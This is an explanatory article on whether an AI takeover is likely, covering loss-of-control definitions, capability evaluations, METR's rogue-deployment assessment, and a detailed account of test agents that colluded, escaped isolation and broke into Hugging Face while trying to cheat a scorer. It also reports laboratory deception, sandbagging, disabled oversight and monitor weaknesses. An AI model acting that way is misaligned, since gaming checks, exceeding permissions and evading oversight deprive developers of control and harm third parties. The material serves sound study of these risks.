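# Why an AI takeover is judged unlikely for now, and how far dependence on computers changes that

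## What would an AI takeover be, and what exactly is said to be unlikely?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain decisive, irreversible control over human affairs against people's will. Novelists imagined something like it in the nineteenth century, and since the 2010s scientists, company heads and governments have argued over it as a practical risk. Many who study the risk, including some who find it alarming, think today's AI systems could not bring about a takeover. But they often add that societies already run their payments, power supply and communications on computers, so an AI that could control or disable those computers might not need armies or robots.

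### The terms

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs that learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Stealing an AI therefore means copying the file that holds its weights, and an AI that left its owner's computers would have to copy that file elsewhere. Compute means the specialised chips and electricity needed to train and run a model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

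An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a code editor or a command line. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, adds that an agent works with little or no human oversight. An agent can act on other computers itself, whereas a chatbot that only writes text needs a person to act on its suggestions.

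Official assessments tend to use the term "loss of control", which is broader than "takeover". Bengio, Clare and colleagues use it for scenarios in which AI systems begin to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Loss of control is active when an AI undermines control by its own actions, such as disabling the software that monitors it, and passive when people give up control by relying on AI too much, which can happen without any AI trying to undermine it.

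A takeover would be one form of losing control of AI, and many other forms would fall well short of it. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that have earned money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. It reports credible fears among scientists that some AI systems may soon become an invasive species in cyberspace. If nobody could remove such agents, people would have lost control of them, but the agents would not necessarily govern people.

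### Four outcomes that go by one name

An AI "takeover" may mean any of four outcomes, which differ in what the AI would end up controlling and in what people could still do about it.

An AI could disrupt computer systems so that payments fail, hospitals lose their records, or a power company cannot see its own network. The harm could be severe, even if the AI did not survive the attempt. But disabling a system is much easier than using it to govern. Engineers can start repairs, and in the meantime nobody is taking orders from the AI.

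A larger possibility is lasting control of much of the internet, in which an AI would command a great many machines and keep control of them while their owners tried to get them back. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could potentially take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. The owners would still physically possess the machines, but how much that would help them depends on how badly they need the machines running.

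An AI might also gain control of an AI company from within, directing what the company trains, which safety tests it trusts and how it uses its chips. This would give the AI the weights of a frontier model, the compute to run many copies, and influence over how the next model is built. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their internal safety and oversight work, and that human staff may struggle to verify the results. However, managers can still take this work back from the AI systems, and the company remains subject to courts and police and dependent on its electricity supplier.

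The last outcome is rule over states. Governments would obey the AI or give way to it, and it would direct the laws, taxes, police and armies through which states compel people. Of the four outcomes, only this one plainly meets the definition of a takeover. The others could be steps towards it, and lasting control of the internet might come close to a takeover in a society that could not function offline. Someone can consistently expect AI to cause serious disruption within a year and still think it is far from being able to rule states. Calling such disruption "unlikely for now" is a much stronger claim than saying the same of rule over states, and most people who defend the phrase are referring to rule over states.

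### The conditions that must all hold

The argument for "unlikely for now" starts from the number of things that would have to go the AI's way. For a takeover to succeed, four conditions must hold together:

1. The AI has the abilities. It can plan over long periods, deceive people, break into computers and recover from its own mistakes, outside the laboratory as well as in it.
2. It tries. It uses those abilities to gain control, because its training left it with aims that conflict with people's or because someone instructed it to.
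3. It keeps running against opposition. People who discover the attempt will delete copies, cut off accounts and shut down machines, and the AI must outlast them.
4. It overcomes those who resist. Survival in hiding is not rule, and at some point the AI must make governments and populations comply.

"Tries" is a statement about behaviour. It carries no assumption that the system is conscious or wants power as a person might.

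Sceptics made a similar argument well before the present generation of AI. In 2014 Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering in Bristol, listed a series of events that would all have to happen for AI to become a threat. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, quoted the list three years later in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. People would have to build an AI equal to a human. The AI would then have to understand its own workings, improve itself into a superintelligence and start to consume resources, and people would have to fail to switch it off. Winfield concluded that the risk, "while not impossible, is improbable". The four conditions above are less demanding in one respect, because the AI need not redesign itself if human engineers can make it capable enough.

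Bengio, Clare and colleagues instead list three factors: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the AI access and opportunity. They count the ability to persist and to fend off other actors among the capabilities. Listing persistence and victory separately makes it easier to see what difference human opponents make and where dependence on computers matters.

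The chance that all four conditions hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If, for illustration, each of these four chances were one in ten, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000.

The argument could fail because the conditions are not independent, so one advance in ability could raise several of the probabilities at once. If a new model certainly had the abilities, they might also raise its chances of outlasting opposition and of overcoming resistance to nine in ten each. If the chance that it tried stayed at one in ten, the product would be 1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about one in twelve, which is some 800 times the original risk.

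A failure at any point in the chain would stop that takeover attempt. Shermer wrote that it would negate the apocalypse, but other systems or later models could make further attempts, and the argument has to hold against each of them. However, a failed attempt that people noticed would warn them and give them time to respond.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". They found rudimentary forms of the relevant abilities in laboratory tests, but a real loss of control would require an AI to combine several of them, in sequence and over a long time. In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues wrote that evidence of such abilities was growing but that the abilities remained insufficient. If the systems cannot bring about a loss of control by their own actions, they cannot seize power over states. The two judgements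 are not fully independent, because the July document cites the February one on this point, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the February report and sat on the steering committee of the July one.

### What "for now" leaves open

The judgment that takeover is unlikely applies only to the present. A person can put the chance near zero for this year and high for the next ten. According to Franzen, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI act as people intend) at Anthropic, estimated in September 2026 that AI had a greater than 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade. Extinction is a different outcome from takeover, but the estimate shows how much danger a person can expect from AI in the future. Franzen himself worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

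Much of the expert disagreement is about that later period. Bengio, Clare and colleagues trace it to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. Two experts can therefore accept the same test results for today's models and still disagree widely about the risk.

### The exception for dependence on computers

The qualification about computers has at least three readings, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

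On one reading, dependence gives an attacker more to seize. Bengio, Clare and colleagues name three features of an AI's surroundings that affect the danger: criticality (how important the systems it touches are), access (the channels through which it can act) and permissions (what it has authority to do). An energy grid or a cloud computing platform is highly critical. An AI that controlled one could threaten a government without needing soldiers, which would make it easier to overcome resistance. This reading applies to dependence on ordinary computers as much as to dependence on AI, since an intruder can exploit a badly protected pump controller whether or not its owner uses AI.

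Another reading is that dependence makes people reluctant to use the off switch. If a hospital or a bank cannot work without a system, its managers will hesitate to shut it down even when they have reason to distrust it, which would help a dangerous AI keep running. Bengio, Clare and colleagues allow for this by including scenarios in which regaining control is possible but would involve extreme losses.

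The remaining reading is that dependence on computers is already a partial surrender of control. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence until people no longer have meaningful control over their institutions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people working with an AI on an annotation task were less likely to correct its errors when correction took extra effort. This is small-scale evidence of the habit that would lead to such a loss, but it is far from showing that a state would surrender control.

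Dependence on computers is also different from dependence on AI judgement. A firm may be unable to do without its payroll program, but the program applies rules that people chose and can change. People begin to surrender control when they stop making or checking the decisions themselves. Whether that could end in a takeover depends partly on the definition, because each step would be voluntary and a takeover happens against people's will. The February finding of no immediate risk does not settle the question either, because the chapter containing it covers active loss of control and largely leaves out the passive kind.

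### From Turing to the sceptics of the 2010s

The British mathematician Alan Turing told the public in a 1951 talk that intelligent machines could one day "take control". CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* (2026) cites this remark alongside Amodei's warning. Turing referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which people keep control by doing without most machines. They have banned most mechanical inventions and destroyed every machine invented in the previous 300 years, according to an Ars Technica article excerpted in Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*.

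Turing also considered the off switch, and said that even if people could keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species. People disagree about how seriously he meant all this. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2018) presents the remarks as satire, points out that he called the prospect "remote", and concludes that the time to plan for it is far off, if it ever comes. His full phrase was "remote but not astronomically remote", and he added that the prospect could certainly give people anxiety.

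In the 2010s the best-known sceptical replies came from people who ran AI businesses, in answer to Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had both warned of the dangers of AI in 2014. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, told the interviewer in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he saw no "realistic path" to such an outcome from the technology of the day. He compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. The forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("unfriendly AI") quotes him at more length, saying that overpopulation there might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but that working on it now would not be productive. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the comparison in March 2016 and admitted that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry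 about, so his claim was that the danger was very distant.

Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in remarks quoted by Gizmodo that people would notice computers turning against them and start shutting them down. He described the AI moving from computer to computer while people raced it to the last one, and dismissed the scene as something out of a film. He said nothing at the time made such scenarios possible. His answer assumes that people would notice in time, could reach the computers, and could tolerate losing them.

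Schmidt's position changed. OODA Loop's *Former Google exec* (2018) reported that at a security conference in February 2018 he put such film scenarios "one to two decades away", which would mean between 2028 and 2038. Fortune (2024) reported that by December 2024 he was saying people should seriously think about unplugging a system once it can improve itself, and must make sure the AI cannot counteract the attempt.

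Ng's verdict on the technology of 2015 cannot simply be applied to current systems, because AI has changed greatly since he and Schmidt first gave their answers. In 2017 Shermer argued that slow progress left plenty of time to build in checks. By July 2026 Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues were describing frontier models increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks on their own, and widely available agents that can operate a user's whole computer, often with access to private files and email. Two months later CBS News referred to several incidents of agents "going rogue".

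## What abilities would a takeover need, and do today's systems have them?

The first condition for a takeover is ability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues list seven abilities that could help an AI system escape human control. This section also covers skill at attacking computers, which is not in their table but which they say elsewhere could help a system resist attempts to regain control. Experts disagree about which of these abilities a system would need and how strong each would have to be.

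| Ability | What it means | Why a takeover would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Making and carrying out plans, using tools and delegating tasks, despite obstacles | The operation could last for months with no person directing it |
| Deception | Systematically causing false beliefs, including beliefs about the AI's own aims | People who understood the plan could stop it early |
| Theory of mind | Inferring and predicting what people believe, want and think | The AI would have to anticipate its opponents |
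| Situational awareness | Having and using information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it | It would have to pass safety tests and choose its moment |
| Oversight evasion | Getting round monitoring or disabling it | Developers watch what their systems do |
| Persuasion | Convincing people to believe or do something | Many steps need a person's hands or permission |
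| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself | A single copy is easy to delete |
| Cyber offence | Breaking into computers and exploiting flaws in software | It would need machines, and ways to hold off people trying to regain control |

### How good the evidence is

Researchers have tested most of these abilities, often in contrived settings. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such tests prove. It covers 19 studies of eight properties. Five of the properties match rows of the table: agency, deception, situational awareness, persuasion and replication. The other three (self-preservation, exploiting loopholes in tests, and learning the wrong goal from training) concern what a system tends to do more than what it can do.

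Three of the authors separately rated each study for three kinds of validity, and the majority decided. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it targets, for example deception rather than the repetition of memorised text. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. A study that failed any of the three could support only a "speculative" judgement.

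They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", a phrase that describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. No study was sound enough to establish firmly that a system had one of the properties, and none had high external validity. The case was weak even though they had chosen studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results. They attribute the weakness to the tests and do not treat it as a sign that the abilities are missing. A realistic test of the most dangerous properties may never be possible, because no responsible researcher would let an AI make a real attempt.

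The review appeared in October 2026 but covers models only up to mid-2025. It therefore provides a baseline for judging later evidence, but little information about current systems.

### Planning and working alone

In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported that agents consistently failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Coding agents could reliably finish some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour.

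METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, soon found much greater abilities. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents were completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. On one benchmark, agents had to recreate a complex program without seeing its code. They could check their work at any moment by comparing the two programs' output.

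METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. People and models attempt the same tasks, and METR rates each task by how long it took the people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues put the horizon's average doubling time since 2019 at seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives four months. In a year, the horizon would become a little over three times as long at the slower rate and eight times as long at the faster one.

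The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

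Models perform much worse on tasks where success is hard to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest tests of public models. In one test, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The gap is closing, though. METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

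Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizon estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's own data on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

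The difference matters because a takeover would involve both kinds of work. An agent attempting a break-in can often see at once whether it worked. It gets no such signal when deciding whom to approach, how long to wait or whether an opponent has noticed, and a wrong guess may be irreversible. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains the pattern through what METR calls hill-climbing, which means making many small attempts, getting quick feedback on each and improving from there. Where hill-climbing was difficult or risky, agents often made errors that competent people would probably have avoided.

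Some of the errors were basic. 80,000 Hours describes a trial in which Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model, had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. In four runs it made nothing. In a separate experiment by Andon Labs, an AI running a shop in San Francisco ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. Both results date from spring 2026 or earlier, and later models may well do better.

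Small error rates also add up over a long operation. If a plan has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the plan in about 37% of attempts. At 99.9%, it will succeed in about 90%. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how a small gain in reliability at each step could make a long plan much more likely to succeed.

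### Deceiving, reading and persuading people

Researchers have produced deception in the laboratory many times. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe a model told to reach its goal "at all costs". It disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about its actions when researchers confronted it. Uuk and colleagues had broader evidence for deception than for any other property, with seven assessments of individual studies, but rated it only weakly plausible because the models may have been matching patterns in artificial prompts. Evidence from outside the laboratory has grown since. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* on a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

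A takeover would require deception that survives an investigation, which is much harder than telling a lie. In October, Rein (2026) wrote in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that AIs still seemed "relatively bad" at concealing misbehaviour from human reviewers. When agents hacked other companies, they left plenty of evidence behind. These incidents show that many attempts at concealment fail, but not how many succeed, because an agent that hid its actions perfectly would not appear among them.

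The most relevant evidence on theory of mind is about understanding opponents. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic assembled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past the company's monitoring. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's best internal models could barely do better than chance at telling the effective strategies from the ineffective ones. A test with only 32 items could easily miss a modest skill, but an AI about to outwit a government should find such a test easy. Recognizing good strategies is also probably easier than inventing them.

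Today's systems look stronger at persuasion. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content. In one study, people who used a chatbot to help them write shifted their own opinions towards those the model suggested. In another, researchers trained models on people's ratings of their answers. The models became better at convincing the raters that their answers were correct, but the answers did not become more accurate.

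These effects are real, though the people in the studies had little at stake and no reason to be on guard. A takeover would require people to act against their own interests, perhaps at the risk of prison, while others warned them not to. Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence on persuasion was limited to narrow experiments or a few studies.

### Recognising tests and evading oversight

The sources disagree most about situational awareness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues say leading models are starting to show it reliably, and they quote passages in which OpenAI's o3 model, while working on a strange task, wrote that the task might be a test. Uuk and colleagues rate it "weakly implausible", the only negative one of their eight ratings.

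Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of the term. Uuk and colleagues include self-knowledge, which researchers often measure by asking a model about itself, but a correct answer may be something the model memorised in training. Their rating also depends on how strictly they score the studies, and would range from "highly implausible" on a conservative reading to "weakly plausible" on a generous one. There is better evidence for a narrower skill, noticing that a task looks like a test. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite tests of Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The model mentioned very often that it might be under evaluation, so Apollo concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was.

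An AI that recognises tests could hide its other abilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe some laboratory experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. That warning was a strong hint to score low, and a takeover would require an AI to hide its abilities without one.

As for evading oversight, METR found that the AI companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but had weaknesses that a skilled enough agent could exploit. Current agents were poor at exploiting these weaknesses. 80,000 Hours reports that the agents made obvious mistakes, such as giving incoherent justifications.

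### Breaking into computers and staying there

Current systems come closer to what a takeover would require in cyber offence than in any other ability. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that Anthropic's model was misused in 2025 for a largely automated set of attacks, and that new models have since raised the number of real flaws people find in some critical software by over 1,000%. They single out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected defenders in April 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, it found new flaws in operating systems, wrote programs to exploit them and escaped from environments in which Anthropic had tried to confine it.

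Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that policymakers should treat such a model as a loss-of-control risk as well as a tool that criminals might misuse. Their argument holds for this one ability, because a human criminal and an AI acting by itself can exploit the same flaw in a server. But breaking in is only the start of an operation, and defenders will soon respond to an obvious intruder. The two studies of self-replication that Uuk and colleagues examined had conflicting results.

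### METR's assessment inside four companies

Tests of individual abilities don't show how much an agent could do with them in a real setting. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) addresses this for the setting where an AI would have the most to gain, the company that built it. Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents inside a company could start and sustain a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

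METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. The division is useful because testing a model by itself can show means and perhaps motive, but not opportunity, which depends on the company's security.

METR assessed whether agents had the means by drawing on six benchmarks, the companies' own experience and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. On motive, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, though they often cheated or overreached to complete hard tasks.

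METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. In 80,000 Hours' account, an agent could take roughly as much compute as the employee using it could access, run other agents on it and hide this from casual oversight. It could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. To do so, it would have to maintain its access, create backups, coordinate with them and keep its records consistent, all without a serious mistake.

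The exercise covered only agents intentionally causing harm within an AI company, according to METR's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. That leaves out people who misuse AI, and agents that customers or criminals run elsewhere. METR did not set out to measure whether AI could rule a state, although Secure AI Now, in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, takes METR to mean that current agents could not directly take over.

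Agents that cannot survive an investigation by one company probably could not survive the combined efforts of many companies and governments. But an AI company is unusually well placed to catch an agent, because it knows the model, owns the machines and keeps the logs. An agent on badly run machines elsewhere might face less capable defenders, at least at first. The argument also assumes that the company takes the threat seriously and investigates.

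METR is open about its dependence on the companies. Any participant could withdraw silently and for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether other companies started the process and then left. Participants could also redact or anonymise their own information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. However, no company had the right to approve the published report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

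### The Singapore verdict and the developers' own reports

In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues called current abilities insufficient, using a slightly different list from the one above. Their list adds AI research and development, and earning or seizing money and computing resources without help. More than 100 participants from 13 countries contributed to the document, which grew out of a conference in Singapore in May and several rounds of comments. The verdict is therefore useful as a record of what a varied group of specialists would accept, but it is not a new measurement. Bengio and colleagues describe the assessment of loss-of-control risk as more a matter of prediction than an empirical science.

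Developers know their models more directly and have an interest in finding them safe. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) based its argument that sabotage was unlikely partly on the claim that the company's models had no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, considered abilities such as keeping secrets and acting carefully and decisively. Anthropic also examined six routes to serious harm, including the model copying itself out of the company and a persistent rogue deployment within it. In June, Anthropic (2026) described the alignment risk from a successor, Mythos 5, as "very low".

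Such risk ratings take into account a model's aims and safeguards as well as its abilities. A highly capable model could still be rated "very low" risk because it shows no sign of harmful aims, so the rating does not mean that the model lacks the abilities a takeover would need.

Anthropic's next risk report appeared in August and covered events up to 15 July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Outsiders who study only public models would have missed the highest-scoring of the three. METR reviewed part of the report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked solely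 from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

### What tests can miss

Showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. A model may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find, and users may discover it after release. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations failed to detect how readily GPT-4o flattered people, and the model went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour.

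Evaluators try to find abilities that ordinary tests miss. They test versions of a model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, give it better tools, or slightly alter its weights to bring out suppressed behaviour. These techniques make it less likely that an ability stays hidden, but they do not rule it out, and they work less well if the model recognises the test.

Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. A model may find a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the work, and Naam's comparison suggests that skill on a tidy benchmark can shrink a great deal in an ordinary workplace. Overstatement and understatement need not cancel out. Overstatement is a particular danger with checkable tasks such as coding, while understatement matters most for deception and evading oversight, where a system might have reason to hide its ability. The judgment that a takeover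 is unlikely for now depends heavily on systems being weak in those two areas.

### Do the verdicts of early 2026 still hold?

METR's evidence from inside the companies ends in mid-March 2026, and METR warned then that it expected rogue deployments to become plausibly much more robust in the coming months. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). At twice the earlier rate, the eight months from mid-March to mid-November would bring as much progress as sixteen months did before.

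*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company had said it "may imminently meet". Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. Few outsiders can check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also very unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

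The spring verdict was that agents could start a small rogue deployment but could not sustain a large one. The first part is, if anything, truer of stronger models. The second part rested on agents' poor judgement, clumsy concealment and weak grasp of opponents. The newest evidence, from METR's judgement tasks in November, the companies' data on real work and Rein's account of how agents leave traces, still shows these weaknesses. None of it comes close to showing a system that could combine the abilities in the table over months against alert opponents, so the verdict that current systems could not carry out a takeover remains reasonable in December 2026.

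Even so, that conclusion is less secure than it was in March. The later evidence is indirect, and none of it re-examines, as METR did, whether an agent inside a company could survive a determined search for it. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

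## Do today's AI systems try to gain power?

An AI capable of a takeover would still have to use its abilities to gain control. For a long time, people could only argue about whether a machine would do this, because no machine could act independently enough to provide evidence. The incidents of 2026 are the first substantial evidence from outside contrived experiments.

### The argument over machine drives

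The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in a 2018 essay that natural selection gave humans their drives to dominate others and acquire resources, and that an AI, which did not evolve this way, need not share them however intelligent it becomes. The computer scientist Yann LeCun says that engineers have no reason to give robots a drive such as self-preservation, and that AI would have no desire to take control. Pinker allows that a malicious person could build a dangerous machine, but he expects the safety culture of engineering to prevent people from building one by accident.

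The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that an AI could seek power as a means to another goal, without inheriting human ambition or wanting power for its own sake. Omohundro sees no particular reason for an AI to be hostile or friendly unless its makers program it that way. In Bostrom's example, a machine's only goal is to make paperclips. It can make more if it has more steel and money, but none once somebody switches it off, and people who might interfere are an obstacle. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to win at chess or cure a disease. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful.

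The argument holds only if the machine can recognise and pursue these intermediate goals and its training hasn't firmly ruled them out. The final goal must also be large or long-lasting for much power to be useful. Booking a flight, for example, doesn't require control of a government. LeCun and Pinker could accept the logic and still expect engineers to build machines with modest goals and firm limits.

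The two positions lead to different expectations about ordinary work. If drives have to be built in, a system that cannot finish its task should usually stop or report the problem. Any overreach should come from a fault in its instructions or training, and correcting the fault should stop it. If power helps with almost any goal, systems with harmless assignments can be expected to collect access and computing resources that nobody gave them, to do so more as their abilities grow, and to resist interruption. An AI that sought power for its own sake would keep accumulating control after its task was complete, or when control did not help with the task.

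### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which measures hacking skill. Each agent had to use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

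About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

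OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report that the trouble had begun two months earlier.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents using a message board during ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
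| 4–7 July | Agent activity knocks out a shared internal service; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages, and resumes testing |
| 8 July | An agent with an impossible task starts a new board, and over 50 agents are posting within hours |
| 9 July | Agents break into another organisation's test application, which runs on the cloud service Modal |
| 10 July | An agent obtains access to Hugging Face accounts and shares it |
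| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others join in |
| 12 July | Many agents stop running at once; others reach further into Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster; an alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |

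Hugging Face discovered the attack first, when an AI-assisted monitoring system detected it in routine security data. The company then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not yet know whose model the system used.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network led the company to the ExploitGym agents. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same event.

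The agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, accessed a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. It rebuilt the compromised machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Hugging Face's lockout did not end the attack by itself. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents all stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that some external process killed them. Other agents continued to work against OpenAI's own network until 19 July. OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family.

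### What the agents were after

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check. The agents spent the following days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. They broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues, but the attack did not improve their scores.

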